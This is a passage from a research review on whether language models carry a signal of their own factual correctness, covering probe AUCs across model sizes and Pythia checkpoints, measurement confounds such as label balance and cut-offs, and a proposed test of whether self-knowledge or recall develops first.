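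| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.680 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.770 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, has the highest probe AUC on trivia and medals and ties for the highest on cities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at predicting their own correctness. However, AUC in the table does not rise steadily with model size. The 32-billion-parameter model does worse on trivia than three of the four smaller models, and Llama 3.3 70B has the second-lowest AUC on people's birth years (0.708).

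Llama 3.3 70B is also the only model for which the probe beats the text-only predictor on trivia. For the others, the text-only predictor does better using just the question than the probe does using the activations. The largest model's activations might contain more specific information about its own knowledge, or its errors might be harder to predict from the wording of the question. The second explanation is plausible because its probe's AUC is only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, while its text-only AUC is much lower.

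On new subjects (cities, people and medals), however, the trivia-trained probe beat the text-only predictor in every case except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. A probe can therefore pick up useful information that isn't in the question's text, even in models where it does worse than the text-only predictor on ordinary trivia.

The models differ in size, family, training data and instruction tuning, and with only one model of 70 billion parameters, there is no way to separate the effects of these differences. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B reduces the problem but does not remove it, because only the larger model is instruction-tuned.

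### Why a small model differs from an early checkpoint

Pythia avoids many of these problems because all its models share the same training data. Tamoyan and colleagues compare their results across the four model sizes with those across checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and see the same trend in both. But size and training time can limit recall for different reasons.

Suppose a film appears in 200 documents spread evenly through Pythia's training data. The 70-million-parameter model has processed all 200 by the end of training. The 12-billion-parameter model has processed only about ten after 5% of training, near step 7,000. Both may fail to name the director. The small model may have seen the title often enough to recognise it but lack the capacity to store the director's name. The large model may have enough capacity but too few examples to learn the name.

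Their recall of this fact would be identical, but a familiarity probe might give opposite results. The pattern in Bielik, where models recognise names but unreliably describe what they refer to, could therefore come from limited capacity, so it does not show that a single model becomes familiar with names before it can recall facts about them.

Model size also affects the measurement, because a probe on a larger Pythia model has more weights to fit. The probe has the same number of weights at every checkpoint of one model, but each checkpoint gets different questions wrong, so anyone comparing checkpoints still has to account for changes in the baseline and in the set of errors.

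Most importantly, comparing models of different sizes doesn't show the order in which abilities form during training. The 12-billion-parameter model did not grow out of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and it may have passed through states that no smaller model resembles. If a self-knowledge signal is present at 1.4 billion parameters and absent at 70 million, it could have formed in the larger model before recall, after it or at the same time.

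Researchers could use Pythia to separate the effects of size and training. They could find the checkpoint at which Pythia-12B recalls as many facts from a given set as the finished Pythia-1.4B, then compare the AUC of a correctness probe on each. Similar AUCs would suggest that the correctness signal depends mainly on how much a model recalls. Different AUCs would mean that size or exposure also matters. Because the models share training data, researchers could also count how often the facts each model missed had appeared in its training data by that checkpoint.

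## How much of the apparent order comes from the way it is measured?

Studies of when each ability develops compare a recall curve with a curve for some signal in the model's activations or confidence. Both curves depend on how researchers define a known fact, which questions they ask, how they fit the probe and what level they count as success. Any of these choices can make one curve rise before the other, even if neither ability developed first.

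### A constant probe with changing labels

Suppose there are 1,000 facts about 1,000 people, ranked by fame. A probe's scores reflect only how famous each name is and stay the same throughout training. At an early checkpoint, the model recalls exactly the 50 most famous facts. At a later one, it recalls 500: the original 50, 300 of the next 450, and 150 of the least famous 500. Within each of the last two groups, fame makes no difference to which facts the model recalls.

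| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 50 | 500 |
| Probe AUC | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Probe accuracy, best cut-off | 100% | 70% |
| Majority baseline | 95% | 50% |
| Gain over baseline | 5 points | 20 points |

The probe's score for each fact is the same at both checkpoints, and only the labels have changed. Yet self-knowledge as measured by AUC was perfect early on and declined as recall improved, while self-knowledge as measured by the gain over the baseline grew with recall. Fame predicts recall perfectly when the model has learned only the most common facts, and less well once it has learned some obscure ones and missed some famous ones.

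Tamoyan and colleagues compared several cut-offs for "known" on finished models and chose one partly for the balance of labels it gave. That balance still varied widely between models, and the labels could be even more uneven at early checkpoints.

One remedy is to compare facts about the same subject. For 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects in the same dataset, Gemma 2 2B recalls at least one fact and misses at least one other. A probe that detects only a name's fame would give both facts the same score, so its AUC on such pairs would be 0.5. Researchers would still have to allow for some relations being easier than others.

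Another remedy is to test each checkpoint's probe against the labels from every other checkpoint. In the example, the early probe would predict the later labels exactly as well as the later probe. This would show that the score reflects the facts and not the model's current knowledge of them.

### Is the signal about the question or the model?

Fame is only one clue to a question's difficulty. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the clues in a question predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer it correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The classifier's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

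The embedding model's highest AUC, 0.826, came from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts. A probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.888. When the researchers used different subject areas for training and testing, the embedding model's AUC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Much of the probe's initial success therefore came from learning which subject areas Llama is good at. But its advantage over the embedding model grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so the activations do seem to contain information beyond subject area.

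Seo and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of self-awareness. That assumes a small embedding model captures everything an outsider could learn from the question, but a stronger outsider might do better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* illustrates this with models that reason before answering. Early in the reasoning, a probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier using surface features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same text was a stronger baseline, and the probe did not beat it across questions.

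### Can a model predict its own success better than another model can?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used large language models as the outsiders. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an MMLU exam question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Qwen predicted its own correctness with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

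These accuracies are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen about 84%. Always predicting success would do about as well. The AUCs in the paper's appendix are more informative. Averaging them over both models in a pair prevents the generally better predictor from distorting the comparison:

| Pair of models | Average AUC, predicting itself | Average AUC, predicting the other | Difference |
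|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.005 |

Self-prediction has the higher AUC in all three comparisons, but the differences are tiny. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so self-prediction may have no advantage.

The outside model compared even more favorably with Llama when the predictor could see the answer. Qwen2.5 72B then judged Llama's answers correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for Llama itself. Qwen could probably answer more of the questions correctly, which helps in checking a finished answer but is little evidence about self-knowledge.

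Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did find a small advantage. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of each question, and used each model's activations to predict the success of all three. Across all questions, a model's own activations were generally no better than the best alternative.

However, any two of these models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions. A signal in Gemma's activations about Gemma's success would therefore also predict Llama's quite well. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activations then did better in all nine factual comparisons. In a version that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage on trivia was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC,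 averaged over layers. There was no advantage in mathematics.

This is evidence that the models carry a little model-specific information about factual recall. The published figures imply that the models' own probes had AUCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these trivia questions, close to chance. The test also puts probes that use the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, a probe trained on all the questions will usually predict that Llama will succeed too, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. This disadvantage exists only if models do carry information about their own success, so it exaggerates the gap but doesn't undermine the basic finding.

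The two studies are therefore compatible. Predictions of a model's success depend mostly on difficulty that it shares with other models, and information specific to the model adds a little on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the names and nouns in a factual question account for much of the prediction without the rest of the sentence, like fame in the example above.

A probe with an AUC of 0.75 at an early checkpoint may thus be detecting almost only shared difficulty. To find out when the model-specific part develops, researchers could treat two checkpoints as different models, train a probe on each one's activations, and test both probes on the facts that only one checkpoint recalls. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using OLMo 3's confidence.

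### Correct answers or answers the model believes?

A correctness probe can also detect something about the model other than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled answers from four instruction-tuned models to questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. If a probe detects correctness, it should score right answers that the model rejects higher than wrong answers that the model endorses.

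The probes tended to do the opposite. Lu trained them only on whether answers were correct, then tested the mathematics probes on films and the film probes on mathematics. The probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model endorsed its answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct.

These cases are unusual by design, and the activations came from the end of the answer, so the result may not apply to signals that are present before the answer. If it does, it would affect the timing question, because a model could have a fixed tendency to endorse certain answers. The AUC of a probe that detects this tendency would rise during training just because more of the endorsed answers became correct. Self-knowledge would then appear to track recall even though the signal had not changed.

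### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

Researchers who track a signal across checkpoints can either train a new linear probe at each checkpoint or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them. Training a new probe each time tests whether a checkpoint's activations contain the signal in any linear form, while reusing one probe tests whether they contain it in the same form as the checkpoint on which the probe was trained.

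*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares frozen and refitted probes as OLMo 3 7B learned to write code through reinforcement learning. The probes had to identify which task belonged to a given noun in the prompt. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of the refitted probes fell only to 79.2%, so refitting removed about half of the apparent decline.

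Freezing a probe can create an apparent order in either direction. A probe trained on the final checkpoint may fail on early ones that hold the same information in a different form, making self-knowledge seem to develop late. If the probe is trained on an early checkpoint instead, it may gradually stop working, and self-knowledge will seem to fade while recall improves. Keeping an early cut-off can add to the problem. In the example with 1,000 people, the early cut-off predicts success only for the 50 most famous. Keeping it would reduce accuracy at the later checkpoint from 70% to 55%, while the AUC would stay at 0.72.

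Refitting has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a change in what the probe detects. A probe might rely on fame at step 5,000 and on something more specific at step 100,000, with the same AUC both times. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) defines two measures that could help to reveal such a switch. For two checkpoints A and B,

direction stability = cos(w_A, w_B)

representation drift = average over prompts of [1 − cos(h_A(x), h_B(x))]

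where w is the direction that separates the two classes at a checkpoint, h(x) is the activation vector for prompt x, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the activations have hardly moved but the probe's direction has changed a lot, the probe may be relying on different information. If both have changed, the model may simply have rearranged its activations.

That study compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and the two measures agreed closely. Activations probably change much more in early pretraining, so it would be sensible to report both frozen and refitted probes, and to check whether probes from different checkpoints rank the same facts in the same order.

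### When a probe reaches its ceiling

A model may still be changing when its probe results are flat. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 360 pretraining checkpoints of one model, using TruthfulQA and four other datasets. Probe accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated for the rest of training.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, examines what happens after such a plateau. The probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. Average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at step 36,000.

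Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. This "critical noise" fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which suggests that the distinction became more fragile while accuracy stayed the same.

Noise of a given size does more damage when the activations are small. In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson controlled for this by rescaling each layer's activations to a standard size. Critical noise then barely changed (13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000), so the apparent change after the plateau was mostly a change in the scale of the activations.

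In one experiment, the method still showed a difference when probe accuracies were nearly equal. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated text. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases, but the distinction was most fragile after the repeated statements. It was still most fragile after rescaling, although the interval for the difference between the repeated statements and the fables barely excluded zero.

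The study concerns moral wording, so it cannot show whether a factual correctness signal keeps developing after its AUC levels off. A harder test would check this more directly. Reblitz-Richardson made the moral test harder by using sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. A probe trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth was near chance at step 0, reached 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% near step 9,000. Scores on the simpler test had reached their ceiling by step 4,000. The equivalent for factual self-knowledge would be to test the probe on new relations and on right and wrong answers about equally common subjects.

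### How a cut-off creates a starting point

To say that one ability came first, researchers need a rule for when each began. Reblitz-Richardson dates each distinction from the first checkpoint where average probe accuracy reaches 70%. The results are below, along with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words in the sentence and ignores their order:

| Distinction | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint at 70% |
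|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive and negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 |

The order in which the model seems to learn the four distinctions exactly matches how easy each dataset is for a classifier that uses no language model. Scores on an easier dataset reach any fixed level sooner, so a probe that separates famous names from invented ones could reach 70% long before recall does, even if the model learned about the names and the facts at the same time.

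The dates are also imprecise. The step of 5,000 for moral meaning comes from an average over four ways of dividing the sentences into training and test sets. The individual splits gave 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, a range wide enough to put moral meaning before or after grammar. The date also depends on the cut-off. On the harder test with unfamiliar sentence types, accuracy passed 60% by step 2,000, 70% by step 3,000 and 78% by step 5,000, so any of these steps could count as the starting point. Setting the cut-off at half of each curve's total rise, instead of at a fixed level, makes the result depend on the starting value, as it did for Pythia-6.9B.

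Recall also has a cut-off, since it usually counts only the model's top answer. Suppose the probability of "Nolan", the correct answer, is 5% at step 10,000 and rises by 5 points every 10,000 steps, while the probability of "Spielberg" stays at 32%. The model answers wrongly up to step 60,000 and correctly from step 70,000. If a probe's score rises in line with the probability of "Nolan", five sixths of its rise between steps 10,000 and 70,000 will have happened by step 60,000, when recall is still zero. Self-knowledge then seems to come first only because the probe's score rises gradually while recall changes all at once.

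The remedy is to use a graded measure for both. For recall, this could be the answer margin:

m = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(most probable wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the model prefers the correct answer, and its size shows how close the model is to changing its answer. In the example, the margin would rise from −1.9 at step 10,000 to −0.1 at step 60,000, then become positive.

### A test that could decide the order

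A decisive test would record the answer margin and a probe score for each fact in a fixed set at every training checkpoint. The set has to be large, because a correctness signal is hard to measure when the model gets few answers right. With 10 right answers out of 1,000, an AUC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.17. The margin of error falls to about 0.05 with 10,000 facts and the same 1% recall, which gives 100 right answers.

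The checkpoints have to be close together when recall begins, which in Pythia-6.9B was between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Researchers could repeat the first 5,000 steps, only 3.5% of the full run, and save a checkpoint every 100 steps.

Establishing the order also requires several training runs. Tamoyan and colleagues repeated their probes with three random seeds, but this tests the stability of the probe, not of the order in which a model learns. *PolyPythias* provides a better basis for testing that order, with ten runs of each model size. If self-knowledge and recall were equally likely to come first in each run, the same one would lead in all ten only about 0.2% of the time.

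Even with many checkpoints, a single training run can leave a wide range of lags possible. Ravulapalli and Chadha used every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B to test for a lag between their probe and the model's output, but the interval for the output's starting point still ran from 21% fewer training steps than the probe's to 63% more.

They also discarded an earlier analysis that had chosen the best layer using the test results. Choosing a layer this way can make a signal seem to appear earlier than it does, because the best of many layers will often beat chance by luck. In a decisive test, researchers would choose the layer on separate facts and run the same probes on an untrained network and on shuffled labels.

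The analysis should then check whether the probe adds anything to the model's output confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Gemma 3 27B would endorse its own answers to trivia questions, adding predictors one at a time. The probabilities of the answer's tokens gave an AUC of 0.668, and adding the model's stated confidence raised it to 0.832. A probe on the activations just after the answer did better still. Researchers could use the same method to predict correctness rather than endorsement, before the answer begins.

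For the order itself, the most useful facts are those the model misses at one checkpoint and may or may not recall at the next. Let s(f, t) be the probe's score for fact f at checkpoint t, from a probe trained on other facts, and let m(f, t) be the answer margin. Let n(f) be the number of training passages about the fact that the model has seen by checkpoint t + 1, which researchers can count in Pythia. If p is the probability that the model recalls a missed fact at checkpoint t + 1, then one can estimate

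ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · s(f, t) + c · m(f, t) + d · ln(1 + n(f))

If b is positive, a high probe score predicts that the model is about to learn the fact, even among facts with equal margins and equal exposure. A second equation tests the opposite order, using all the facts:

s(f, t + 1) = a′ + b′ · s(f, t) + c′ · m(f, t) + d′ · ln(1 + n(f))

Here a positive c′ means that a better margin predicts a later rise in the probe's score.

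The signal leads if only b is positive, and recall leads if only c′ is. If both are positive, each helps predict the other and neither clearly comes first. If neither is, the two averages may still rise together, but there is no sign that progress on a fact in one predicts later progress on it in the other. Researchers should also include the type of relation in both equations, since a model may learn all its facts about capitals before most of its facts about composers.

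A positive b would still have two explanations. The activations might contain information about how well the model is learning the fact, or the probe might be responding to the fact itself, which the model has stored but cannot yet produce. Testing the model on the same facts with multiple-choice questions at each checkpoint would help distinguish them. If high probe scores predict later recall only for facts the model can already pick from a list, the probe is probably detecting stored knowledge rather than self-knowledge.
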